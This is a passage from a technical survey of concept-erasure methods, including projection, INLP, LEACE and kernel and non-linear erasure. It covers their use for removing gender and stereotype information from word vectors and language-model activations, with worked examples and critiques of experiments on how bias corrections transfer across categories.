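The new position on v is 0, whatever it was before. To erase a subspace, the engineer subtracts the parts along k perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, bₖ that span it:

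x′ = x − Σⱼ (x · bⱼ)bⱼ

If we erase directions one at a time, they have to be perpendicular. For example, erasing warmth, (1, 0), from the vector (1, 1) leaves (0, 1). Erasing valence, (0.71, 0.71), from that result gives (−0.5, 0.5), which has a warmth component again. Warmth and competence, (0, 1), span the same plane but are perpendicular, so erasing both gives (0, 0).

The four idealised groups show what erasing a single axis can miss.

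| Group | Before (warmth, competence) | After erasing valence | After erasing competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older people | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| The rich | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| The poor | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| The middle class | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

Erasing valence moves the poor and the middle class to the same point but leaves older people and the rich where they were, 2.83 apart. Every group then has a valence of 0, so an audit that measured only valence would find no bias, even though the ambivalent stereotypes of older people and the rich are intact. Making all four groups the same requires erasing both dimensions.

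### A gender direction from ten word pairs

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, used projection to reduce gender stereotypes in 300-dimensional word2vec vectors. They took ten pairs of words, such as she–he and woman–man, and applied PCA to the differences within the pairs. The first component explained most of the variance, whereas the variance of ten random vectors falls off gradually across components. They therefore treated the first component as the gender direction, although their method also works with several directions.

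They then subtracted the gender part from words that should be neutral, such as "nurse", and restored each vector's length to 1. Words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", kept their gender part. An optional step made pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" differ only along the gender direction, so that "babysit" would be equally close to both. But this step also removes the distinction that would let a model prefer "to grandfather a regulation" over "to grandmother a regulation".

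Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that neutral words could also carry gender through their similarity to one another. For example, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of its similarity with "softball" to gender. But they calculated that share by removing the same gender direction, so their measure would miss any gender information elsewhere in the vectors.

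*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) tested whether debiased word vectors still contained gender information. It took the 500 words that leaned most towards "he" before debiasing and the 500 that leaned most towards "she", then used k-means to sort their debiased vectors into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the original genders for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. K-means separates two clusters with a flat boundary, so a linear classifier could have separated the two sets of words at least as well, using at least one more direction that debiasing had not removed.

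Debiasing left most of the similarities between words unchanged. "Nurse" no longer leaned towards "she", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg also trained a non-linear classifier on 1,000 debiased words, and it correctly identified the original lean of 88.9% of 4,000 others. A position of 0 on the erased direction is a poor test of success, because the method guarantees it even when the original lean can still be recovered.

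### Repeating the erasure

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) learns the directions from data instead of using chosen word pairs. Its method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict gender and erases the direction of the classifier's weights from the vectors. It then trains a new classifier on the erased vectors and repeats the process until a new classifier does no better than chance. For an attribute with two values, each round removes one dimension.

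On GloVe vectors, the accuracy of a linear classifier fell from 100% to 54.4% after 10 rounds and to 49.3% after 35. Erasing the differences between ten hand-picked word pairs left it at 80.7%. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions carry gender.

But the number of rounds can be much larger than the number of dimensions that must be removed. In the two sets of vectors from the introduction to probes, the means differ by (1, 1), but the best probe has weights (1/9, 1) and classifies 70% of the vectors correctly. After INLP erases that probe's direction, the means still differ by (0.88, −0.10), and a new probe classifies 56% correctly. INLP therefore needs a second round, which erases the only dimension left. Erasing the difference of means, (1, 1), would have made the means equal in one step and kept the other dimension.

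*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports a similar result for real word vectors. Erasing a single direction, the difference of means, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the words' neighbours less. However, INLP did better on a test of associations between words.

Shah and colleagues erased the directions of their probes for harmful requests, but new probes were still 87% accurate. This does not prove that an engineer would have to erase two dimensions, because erasing a probe's weights usually leaves part of the difference of means.

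### The smallest erasure that stops a linear probe

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, gives an exact condition. No linear predictor can do better than a constant guess if and only if the average vector is the same for every value of the label. If X is the vector and Z the label, the condition is

E[X | Z = i] = E[X] for every i, which is equivalent to Cov(X, Z) = 0

"Better" here can be measured with any convex loss, the kind of error score researchers usually minimise when they train a linear probe. Equal averages are enough because, with a convex loss, replacing each vector with the average for its label can't raise a linear predictor's average loss. If those averages are all the same, the predictor then gives the same answer for every label, so a constant guess does at least as well as the original predictor.

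An eraser has to remove every direction in which the vectors covary with the label. The number of dimensions to remove is the rank of the covariance matrix Σ_XZ, which has one column per label value. Its columns add up to zero, so its rank is at most k − 1 for k values, and at most 1 for two values. For 18 parts of speech in BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still do better than guessing the most common part of speech.

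Many erasers satisfy this condition, and LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least on average:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors, and W whitens them. P picks out the part that covaries with the label, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. Subtracting the result sets each vector's position along the erased directions to the average, not to 0.

The guarantee applies only to the texts used to fit the eraser. If there are few of them, their averages will be poor estimates, so a probe may succeed on new texts.

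### The labels determine the rank

Because the rank depends on the labels, LEACE can stop a linear probe from detecting stereotypes by removing one dimension, even when stereotypes occupy several. In the example with a marker for sentences that generalise, the two opening stereotypes were (3, −2, 4) and (−2, 3, 4), and a neutral sentence was (0, 0, 0). If the only labels are "stereotyped" and "neutral", the difference of means is (0.5, 0.5, 4). Erasing that direction moves the stereotypes to (2.5, −2.5, 0) and (−2.5, 2.5, 0). Their average is now the same as the neutral sentence, so a linear probe trained to detect stereotypes can do no better than chance. But the two stereotypes are still 7.07 apart, so the contrast between "kind but forgetful" and "clever but cold" is unchanged.

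Labelling each text with the group it describes would be more informative. With the 98 groups in *SCoUT*, LEACE could remove up to 97 dimensions. If the groups' averages differed only in warmth and competence, it would remove two. Real averages include random variation, so the measured rank would probably be close to 97 regardless, and a researcher would have to check how much of the difference between the averages lies in the first two dimensions. Some of the remaining difference would be unrelated to stereotypes, since a model has to distinguish doctors from criminals for other reasons.

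### What a non-linear classifier can still read

A classifier that combines entries in non-linear ways can still separate groups whose averages are equal. Suppose the label is whether a group's stereotype is ambivalent. The two ambivalent groups, older people and the rich, have an average position of (0, 0), and so do the poor and the middle class, so LEACE would remove nothing. Yet warmth multiplied by competence is −1 for both ambivalent groups and +1 for the other two, which separates them. The later layers of a language model are non-linear, so they could in principle compute that product.

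In *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, Vargas and Cotterell (2020) tested whether non-linear erasure removes gender better than linear erasure. They extended the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues with kernels, similarity functions that let a linear method use combinations of a vector's entries, such as products. They then trained a non-linear classifier to recover each word's original gender lean.

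| Erasure | Accuracy, word2vec | Accuracy, GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 97.8% |
| Linear | 70.2% | 75.7% |
| Gaussian kernel | 71.6% | 75.4% |
| Sigmoid kernel | 71.5% | 75.3% |
| Laplace kernel | 72.0% | 91.4% |

The kernels gave no clear advantage on this test or on tests of word associations, and Vargas and Cotterell concluded that a linear subspace represents gender bias adequately. Their conclusion is reasonable relative to the kernels they tried, and they note that another non-linear method might work better. But guessing would get 50%, so the linear method had also left a good deal of gender information in place.

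Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, trained an eraser against a classifier that predicted gender. The eraser removed one dimension from the kernel's version of the word vectors, and a neural network converted the result back into ordinary vectors. When the final test used the same kernel as the eraser, accuracy at predicting gender fell from over 99% to between 49 and 75%, depending on the kernel. But a small neural network recovered gender with 97% accuracy after every kind of erasure, including the linear one.

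A score for how strongly male and female names were associated with science and art fell from 1.56 to about 0.74 with every kernel. A method can therefore weaken a stereotypical association considerably while leaving gender almost perfectly readable.

Removing more dimensions may also remove some of the non-linear traces of gender. After 35 rounds of INLP on the same kind of GloVe data, a small neural network recovered gender with 85% accuracy, compared with 97% after one dimension was removed. The two experiments differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

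Newer methods aim to remove every kind of statistical dependence on a concept. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) transform the vectors in small steps, reducing their dependence on gender while preserving information about a task such as predicting professions. They found that earlier non-linear methods still leaked information about gender, and that erasure reduced task accuracy less with vectors from more capable language models. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) instead uses an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input. Its guarantee requires perfect reconstruction and complete independence from the concept. These methods transform the space non-linearly instead of deleting directions from it, so they can't be described by the number of dimensions removed.

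### Equal averages can hide differences within a profession

Ravfogel and colleagues warned in their INLP paper that even a linear probe can recover gender after a successful linear erasure if it is restricted to part of the data. For example, a linear probe might fail to recover gender across a whole set of biographies but still recover it among the nurses.

Suppose there are equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, and 80% of the nurses and 20% of the surgeons are women. Each person's vector has one entry for profession (1 for nurses, −1 for surgeons) and one for gender (1 for women, −1 for men). The average is (0.6, 1) for women and (−0.6, −1) for men. To make these averages equal, an eraser has to remove the direction (1.2, 2), which leaves one dimension.

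| Person | Before (profession, gender) | Position after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (1, 1) | 0.34 |
| Male nurse | (1, −1) | 1.37 |
| Female surgeon | (−1, 1) | −1.37 |
| Male surgeon | (−1, −1) | −0.34 |

Women and men now both average 0, but among nurses the women are at 0.34 and the men at 1.37, so a probe can still identify gender perfectly within the profession. Female nurses and male surgeons have also moved closer together, which makes their professions easier to confuse when the vectors contain noise. Erasing only the gender entry would hide gender within each profession, but a probe could still guess gender from profession with 80% accuracy.

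He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that this conflict is unavoidable. When a binary task and a binary attribute are associated, no erasure can hide the attribute from linear probes both overall and within each task class while preserving any linear information about the task. In four image models, they found that attributes remained readable within classes after LEACE. The proof also applies to vectors from language models. For example, if a model tends to describe women as warmer than men, gender can't be hidden both overall and within each warmth class without losing all linear information about warmth.

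This may help explain why erasing more dimensions sometimes makes decisions fairer. *Null It Out* and *LEACE* both include tests in which a classifier predicted people's professions from BERT vectors of short biographies. For each profession, the researchers compared how often the classifier was right about women and about men. The table gives the root mean square of that gap across professions, a measure of its typical size.

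| Vectors and classifier | Accuracy | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| INLP test, before erasure | 80.9% | 0.184 |
| After INLP | 75.2% | 0.095 |
| LEACE test, before erasure | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, with the classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

LEACE removed one dimension and more than halved the profession classifier's gap between women and men, but most of the gap returned when the researchers refitted the classifier to the erased vectors. INLP used 300 classifiers, each trained to detect gender within a single profession. With the profession classifier also trained on the erased vectors, INLP kept the gap much smaller but lowered accuracy by almost six points. The two tests had slightly different starting points, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that removing one dimension can stop a probe from detecting gender without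 stopping a new classifier from treating women and men differently.

### Erasing race and gender in large models

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested a related method on hiring decisions in models with up to 27 billion parameters. The models showed little bias when given simple prompts that warned against it. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, favouring Black candidates over White candidates and women over men.

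At each layer, the researchers computed one direction for race and one for gender from the difference of means, scaled by how much each entry varies. They then moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups' averages on each direction, using Ogasawara and colleagues' formula for setting a target position. Ordinary projection moves activations to 0 instead, and in preliminary tests this left some models, such as Gemma 3, unable to give valid answers. This may be because projection can change activations much more. If the groups' average positions are 10 and 12, moving both to 11 changes each by 1, while moving both to 0 changes them by 10 and 12.

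The midpoint method reduced the differences in interview rates to less than 1% in most cases and less than 2.5% in all. The directions came from short artificial descriptions of people, but they also worked on real résumés, including ones where the only clue to race was membership in a college alumni group. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell by less than half a point in Gemma 2 and Mistral, and by 1 to 3.7 points in Gemma 3 models.

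One dimension per attribute at each layer was therefore enough to nearly equalise these decisions. A probe might still detect gender after such an erasure, but the decisions hardly depended on it. Karvonen and Marks also describe a less successful earlier attempt, in which other researchers tried to erase a subspace for racial bias from two smaller models. This reduced bias by about half and worked poorly when the prompts were reworded.

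### The cost of erasing too much

The damage from erasure depends more on which dimensions an engineer removes than on how many. *LEACE* erased part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models. It fitted each layer's eraser after applying the earlier ones, because changing one layer alters all the later ones. It then measured how many bits each model needed to predict each byte of text, where fewer is better.

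| Erasure in LLaMA 7B | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| None | 0.69 |
| Random subspace of the same rank | 0.69 |
| Parts of speech, with LEACE | 1.73 |
| Parts of speech, with an older method | 3.24 |

Erasing random dimensions had no visible effect, while erasing the same number of useful ones was very damaging. The older method also stops linear probes, but it removes more than necessary because it ignores correlations between features.

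Warmth and competence are probably less essential to a model than parts of speech, but they are still useful. Erasing both would move the four idealised groups and every individual to the same point. A patient nurse and a cruel one would have the same position on warmth, and the model could no longer use those axes to distinguish a skilled applicant from an incompetent one in a reference letter. Valence was also the clearest dimension in the word vectors that Kozlowski and colleagues studied, so erasing it might affect a lot of text unrelated to social groups.

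Erasing a category axis has the opposite problem. Suppose a text describes a kind but forgetful grandfather, and an engineer erases the model's axis that separates old from young. The model may no longer represent the man as old, but it still represents him as warm and not very able. The erasure could stop the model from inferring forgetfulness from age, but only if the engineer applies it before the layer where the model makes that inference. It may also remove facts the model needs, such as the man's age.

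A more selective method would subtract only what the model adds because of the group:

x′ = x − (μ_g − μ)

Here μ_g is the average activation for texts about group g. Suppose a rich woman's own behaviour would put her at (2, 0), but the stereotype of the rich adds (−1, 1), so the model places her at (1, 1). If the overall average is (0, 0) and the average for the rich is (−1, 1), the subtraction restores (2, 0), which removes the stereotype and keeps the warmth her behaviour showed.

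Subtracting the group's average works only if the stereotype shifts every member by the same amount and the average contains nothing else. If the texts accurately describe rich people who behaved coldly, the subtraction will remove true information. An engineer also has to know which group each text is about, as He et al. point out for a similar method.

### The rank and the test for each answer

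The four candidate answers call for erasing different numbers of dimensions, and for different evidence that the erasure worked.

| If stereotypes lie on | Dimensions to erase | Test of success |
|---|---|---|
| One shared axis | 1 | New probes fail on stereotypes of groups left out of the fitting, including ambivalent ones |
| One axis per category | 1 for each category with two groups, and up to k − 1 for a category with k groups | Decisions no longer depend on the group, and biases in other categories are unchanged |
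| A few content axes | 2 for warmth and competence | Groups have equal averages on both axes, but the model can still describe individuals as kind or able |
| Many dimensions | Up to the number of groups minus 1 to stop linear probes, and possibly more for other classifiers | Linear and non-linear probes fail on new texts, and the model loses little more ability than after a random erasure of the same rank |

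If stereotypes lie on a few content axes, such as warmth and competence, linear erasure can't equalise groups on those axes without also removing information about how warm or competent individuals are. To avoid this, an engineer would have to correct each group separately, or keep the axes and weaken their links to the groups.

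## Evidence from transfer: whether correcting one stereotype corrects others

Engineers who correct one stereotype need to know how the correction affects others, and the effect is also evidence about how a model represents stereotypes. Reducing racial bias should also reduce gender and religious bias if all stereotypes lie on one shared axis, but should leave them unchanged if each category has its own axis, perpendicular to the rest.

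If stereotypes lie on shared content axes, the effect of correcting one group's stereotype on other groups should depend on which groups share a quadrant. Suppose (0, 0) is neutral and older people are at (1, −1) on warmth and competence. Adding (−1, 1) moves them to neutral, which removes their stereotype. The table shows what the same shift does to other groups.

| Group | Before (warmth, competence) | After | Distance from neutral, before | After |
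|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older people | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | 1.41 | 0 |
| Housewives | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | 1.41 | 0 |
| The poor | (−1, −1) | (−2, 0) | 1.41 | 2 |
| The middle class | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | 1.41 | 2 |
| The rich | (−1, 1) | (−2, 2) | 1.41 | 2.83 |

The correction transfers fully to housewives, even though age and gender are different social categories, but it doubles the stereotype of the rich. By contrast, erasing both dimensions would move all five groups to (0, 0), so one erasure could correct every category.

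Transfer is informative only if the correction works on its own target. A correction for racial bias that leaves racial bias unchanged can't show whether racial and gender bias are linked. The model also has to keep its other abilities. A badly damaged model chooses between a stereotype and its opposite almost at random, which lowers bias scores in every category, just as correcting a shared axis would.

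### Removing warmth and competence from word vectors

Omrani, Kennedy, Atari and Dehghani tested the prediction about erasure on static word vectors in *Social-Group-Agnostic Word Embedding Debiasing via the Stereotype Content Model*. For each dimension, they took 15 pairs of opposites, such as able–unable for competence and sociable–unsociable for warmth, and found a subspace by applying PCA to the differences between the paired words' vectors. They removed each subspace with methods others had used to remove gender. For comparison, they also removed directions built from word pairs for gender, race or age.

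Their main test takes two sets of words, such as male and female ones, and ranks a list of professions by cosine similarity to each set. The score is the correlation between the two rankings, so 1 means the professions are in the same order in both. The table gives averages over 30 samples of word pairs, for ordinary projection and for a variant called partial projection.

| Bias tested | No debiasing | Projection, own category | Projection, warmth and competence | Partial projection, own category | Partial projection, warmth and competence |
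|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Race | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Age | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Omrani and colleagues conclude that removing warmth and competence works about as well as removing each category's own direction. This holds for partial projection, where the scores differ by at most 0.03, but not for ordinary projection on age, where removing the age direction raised the score to 0.60 and removing warmth and competence raised it only to 0.34. For gender, ordinary projection had almost no effect with either set of word pairs.

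Partial projection has a feature that may explain its high scores. It replaces each word's vector w with

w′ = μ + r(w) + s(w)

Here r(w) is the word's vector without its component along the removed direction, and s(w) restores some of that component, mainly for words that define the bias. The remaining term, μ, is the average vector of the defining words and is the same for every word. Adding the same vector to words for young and old people makes the two sets more alike, so they may rank professions more similarly whatever direction the method removes. The jump from 0.34 to 0.95 for age suggests that the method matters more than the choice of subspace. Repeating the test with unrelated pairs, such as hot–cold, would show how much the choice of subspace matters.

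The results were less favourable on an analogy test, which measures how often the vectors complete "man is to woman as doctor is to" with "doctor" or a synonym. For gender, race and age, removing warmth and competence by partial projection scored lower than removing the category's own direction. For gender and age, it also scored lower than no debiasing. Omrani and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences on this test, because it relies on a software library to list synonyms and plural forms.

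The erasure also lowered accuracy on a standard set of analogies from 39% to 29%. Accuracy was 25% after partial projection for gender, race and age together, so a shared correction may do less damage than three separate ones, but it still removes a lot of useful information.

Ungless, Rafferty and colleagues (2022), in *A Robust Bias Mitigation Procedure Based on the Stereotype Content Model*, applied the same idea to contextual vectors. They found that words for warmth and competence captured bias better than words for pleasantness, which is close to valence. This result favours two content axes over a single good–bad axis. They also reduced stereotypes by training a model further, without harming its performance on other tasks.

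### Correcting one category at a time in ten models

The largest of these transfer experiments found mostly unwanted effects. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four techniques to ten models with one to seven billion parameters. Each of the 160 interventions targeted gender, race, religion or profession, and was evaluated on all four. Of the 640 evaluations, 160 measured the effect on the targeted category and 480 measured the effect on the others.

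Two of the four techniques used projection to remove one direction from the model's activations. "Logit steering" removed it at the second-to-last layer, and "activation patching" removed it at the last five layers. The third technique used the prompt to instruct the model to avoid the bias. The fourth, BiasEdit, trained small networks to change some of the model's weights.

The test was StereoSet, a benchmark that offers three continuations of a sentence. After "My neighbor is Hispanic", the stereotype is "He doesn't speak English", the anti-stereotype is that he went to college and teaches, and the unrelated option is "Dogs have funny tails". The coherence score L is the percentage of items where the model finds at least one of the related continuations more likely than the unrelated one. The stereotype score S is the percentage where it prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype, so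 50 means no preference. The combined score is

ICAT = L × min(S, 100 − S)/50

The score ranges from 0 to 100, and higher is better. It improved significantly for the targeted category in 20.6% of cases and worsened significantly in 31.5% of the evaluations on other categories. Chand and colleagues infer that models represent gender, race and the other categories as overlapping subspaces, so changing one disturbs the rest.

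### Entanglement, damage or noise?

The combined score, ICAT, can fall without any change in stereotyping. A model with a coherence score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 has an ICAT of 90 × 40/50 = 72. If an intervention lowers coherence to 86 and leaves the stereotype score at 60, ICAT falls by 3.2 points. It falls by the same amount if coherence stays at 90 and the stereotype score rises to 61.8.

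The observed changes were about this size. Interventions against racial bias lowered the score for profession by 3.20 points on average, and interventions against profession bias lowered it by 3.16. Because the drop was similar whether or not profession was the target, general damage to the model explains it at least as well as a link between race and profession does. Coherence also fell in seven of the ten models, and smaller models generally lost more.

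The stereotype score on its own is more informative, but it shows that many interventions failed on their own target.

| Technique | Runs that lowered the targeted stereotype score |
|---|---|
| Projection at one layer | 35% |
| Projection at five layers | 42.5% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 45% |
| BiasEdit | 72.5% |

Each technique had 40 runs. Projection at one layer succeeded in 14, fewer than the roughly 20 expected from an intervention that moved scores up or down at random. This technique is the most direct test of whether a bias lies along one direction, but it mostly failed on the bias it targeted, so its effects on other biases provide little evidence about how the categories overlap.

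The failure isn't strong evidence against single directions either, because the directions may have been poor. Chand and colleagues built category axes from pairs such as "He is" and "She is", or "Black person" and "White person". A Black–white axis has no obvious connection to a stereotype about a Hispanic neighbour. They also computed the directions from the final layer but removed them at earlier layers, where the same concept may have a different direction. Finally, they applied PCA to the differences within the pairs. If the PCA subtracted the average difference first, as standard software does, it discarded the difference the pairs had in common.

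Religion had both the largest beneficial and the largest harmful spillovers, but this may be because the benchmark has only 78 items about religion, compared with 976 about race. If an intervention flips the model's preference at random on about 13% of items, it changes 10 religion items, and the stereotype score typically moves by √10/78, or 4.1 points. For race, it changes about 125 items, and the score moves by 1.1 points. Religion would therefore look much more sensitive even if the model treated both categories identically. Gender, with 242 items, was the next most sensitive category, which also fits this explanation. Chand and colleagues take the religion result as a sign that models entangle religion with other categories, but they acknowledge that small samples could have amplified the effects.

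Overlap between the axes would also predict a different pattern. If the axes for racial and religious bias overlap with the same sign, an intervention that reduces one bias should reduce the other. Interventions would frequently worsen other biases only if the axes overlapped with opposite signs, or if the groups started on opposite sides of them. Both are possible, but the cosines between the four directions would be better evidence than the combined scores.

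Even a lower off-target stereotype score can result from damage to the model. BiasEdit produced the three largest reductions, but in one of those runs coherence fell by more than 20%. If a model with a stereotype score of 60 began choosing at random on half the items, it would score 55 without having unlearned anything about a particular group.

### Training on gender and testing on other categories

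Training can change a model more thoroughly than projection does, so it is more likely to correct the targeted stereotype. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three models on 3,847 questions about gender from BBQ, the multiple-choice benchmark that Siddique and colleagues used for steering. They used Direct Preference Optimization, which makes a model more likely to give a preferred answer than a rejected one. They then tested the models on held-out gender questions and on all the other categories.

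Accuracy rose in every category in all three models, as we would expect if the categories shared an axis. But this pattern changes when the questions are split by whether the context determines the answer.

| Model | Average gain, all questions | Context doesn't settle the answer | Context settles the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 14.5 points | 2.8 | 26.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.6 | 3.7 | 11.4 |
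| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.7 | 2.9 | 5.5 |

Most of the gain came from questions with a known answer, where the models had too often declined to name a person. They seem to have learned when to answer, which helps in every category but isn't a belief about any group. Mistral also learned to reply in the required format, and its share of valid answers rose by 5 to 11 points in most categories.

On questions that the context doesn't settle, where the only correct answer is "unknown", accuracy for physical appearance fell significantly in all three models, and accuracy for disability and sexual orientation fell in Llama. Paraschou and colleagues call this bias spillover. However, lower accuracy on these questions shows only that the models named someone more often, not that they chose the stereotyped person more often than the other one.

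Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, found more favourable transfer in small models such as BERT. They trained the models to make nearly the same predictions when only the gender or racial group in a prompt changed. Another benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, compares a stereotyped sentence with a less stereotyped one, and a score of 50 again means no preference. Scores on this benchmark also shifted for socioeconomic status, nationality, religion and physical appearance.

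BERT's overall score fell from 60.5 to 51.9. Damage to the model could explain this drop, because a model choosing at random would score 50. TinyBERT's score fell from 58.2 to 46.2, which random choices alone probably can't explain, so some of the training seems to have transferred. Lan and colleagues suggest that the biases are correlated inside the models. But the training may instead have taught the models to give less weight to any word that names a group, which would reduce bias in every category even if each had its own axis.

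### From five national stereotypes to 45 others

Transfer within a single category is easier to find. In *BiasGym*, Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) studied nationality stereotypes in five models. For each of five stereotypes, such as always being late, they added a new token to a model's vocabulary to stand for an imaginary country. They trained only the new token's vectors, using 500 short texts that applied the stereotype to that country.

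The token made it easier to find the attention heads that favoured a stereotyped answer. The researchers could then switch those heads off, or steer the model using the average difference between its activations on unbiased and biased texts. Another model rated the strength of stereotypes in the output from 0 to 3.

Islam and colleagues tested transfer on 66 sentences covering 45 other stereotypes, such as "Americans are overweight" and "Indian people love discounts". Both interventions included a prompt for the model to explain the stereotype first, so the fairest comparison is with that prompt alone.

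| Model | Original | Prompt alone | Prompt and heads switched off | Prompt and steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Steering almost eliminated the new stereotypes, although the prompt alone accounted for much of the reduction. The starting scores were also low, at about 0.5 or less out of 3.

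Islam and colleagues conclude that existing biases share a space inside the model, and that a reusable set of heads controls stereotyping. The evidence supports a narrower claim, because the new stereotypes were mostly about nationalities too. The interventions could therefore be acting on a category axis, or on generalisations about countries. The researchers also applied their methods to gender, race and religion, but they trained on all three, so this didn't test transfer between categories.

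A control with random heads weakens the case further. On the original five stereotypes, switching off 12 of the heads found only with the help of the new token lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 1.49 to 1.14. Switching off 12 random heads lowered it to 1.22, which is 77% of that reduction. In the other four models, random heads produced 30 to 44% of the reduction that the chosen heads did. So the choice of heads matters, but a good part of the effect comes from switching off any heads at all.

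The steering vectors are also evidence against a single axis. Islam and colleagues tested the vectors for the five stereotypes separately and averaged the results, because averaging the vectors gave an unstable direction. If all five had pointed mainly along one shared axis, their average would have too. On BBQ, however, Siddique and colleagues found that the average of the category vectors worked at least as well as separate vectors in most comparisons.

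### Transfer matrices

The most direct test is a transfer matrix. A researcher computes a vector for each bias, measures how each vector affects every bias, and puts the results in a table with one row per vector and one column per bias. Similar effects across the table would suggest a shared axis. Effects only on the diagonal, where each vector is applied to its own bias, would suggest separate axes. Shared content axes would produce blocks of groups that respond alike, and groups in opposite quadrants would show effects with opposite signs.

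*CogBias* found a nearly uniform transfer matrix for reasoning errors, but 100 random vectors worked about as well as the learned ones. This test therefore needs random vectors as a control.

*FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports two matrices for social bias that come close. It used Llama 2 13B and 11 BBQ categories, two of which combine race with gender or with socioeconomic status. One matrix shows how well a probe trained on each category detects biased answers in the others. Accuracy was above 90% within a probe's own category but below 80% in other categories. The other matrix compares the categories' steering vectors, each a difference of means. Every pair had a cosine similarity above 0.90, which would normally be very strong evidence of a shared direction.

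The texts behind the vectors suggest a simpler explanation. Both texts in each pair asked the same unanswerable question and differed only in the final answer letter, which stood for "not enough information" in one and the stereotyped person in the other. The vectors may therefore capture the difference between declining to answer and naming someone, which would be almost the same in every category, whatever the model associates with each group. The probes' data also included questions with a known answer, where the unbiased choice was often a person. The probes therefore couldn't rely on abstention alone, which may be why they transferred less well.

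The steering results fit this explanation. A single vector built from all the categories reduced Llama 3 8B's bias score on unanswerable questions from 13.6 to 0.7. But the model's accuracy on all questions fell from 71% to 62%, as we would expect if it declined to answer too often. When Li, Fan and colleagues applied the vector only when a probe detected bias, accuracy rose to 90%.

On CrowS-Pairs, which has no option to abstain, this selective version lowered the stereotype score by only 0.4 to 1.5 points in six models. The probe may have detected bias less often there, since its training questions looked very different. In free text, bias as rated by another model fell by 0.2 to 6.1 points on a 100-point scale, so the vector may do slightly more than make models abstain.

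A matrix of cosines also shows only how similar the vectors are, not how each one affects the other categories. Siddique and colleagues built category vectors for BBQ, each from 300 pairs of prompts, and these vectors could be used to fill in a matrix of those effects.

Even a complete matrix of BBQ categories could miss shared content axes, because a category can contain groups at opposite ends of an axis. Socioeconomic status, for example, includes the poor, who might start at −1 on competence, and the rich, who might start at 1. If a vector made for older people raises competence by 1, the poor move to 0, which corrects their stereotype, and the rich move to 2, which strengthens theirs. The average distance from neutral is 1 before and after, so the matrix would show no transfer from age to socioeconomic status, even though the vector changed how the model represents both groups. A matrix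 with a separate column for each group would show both effects.
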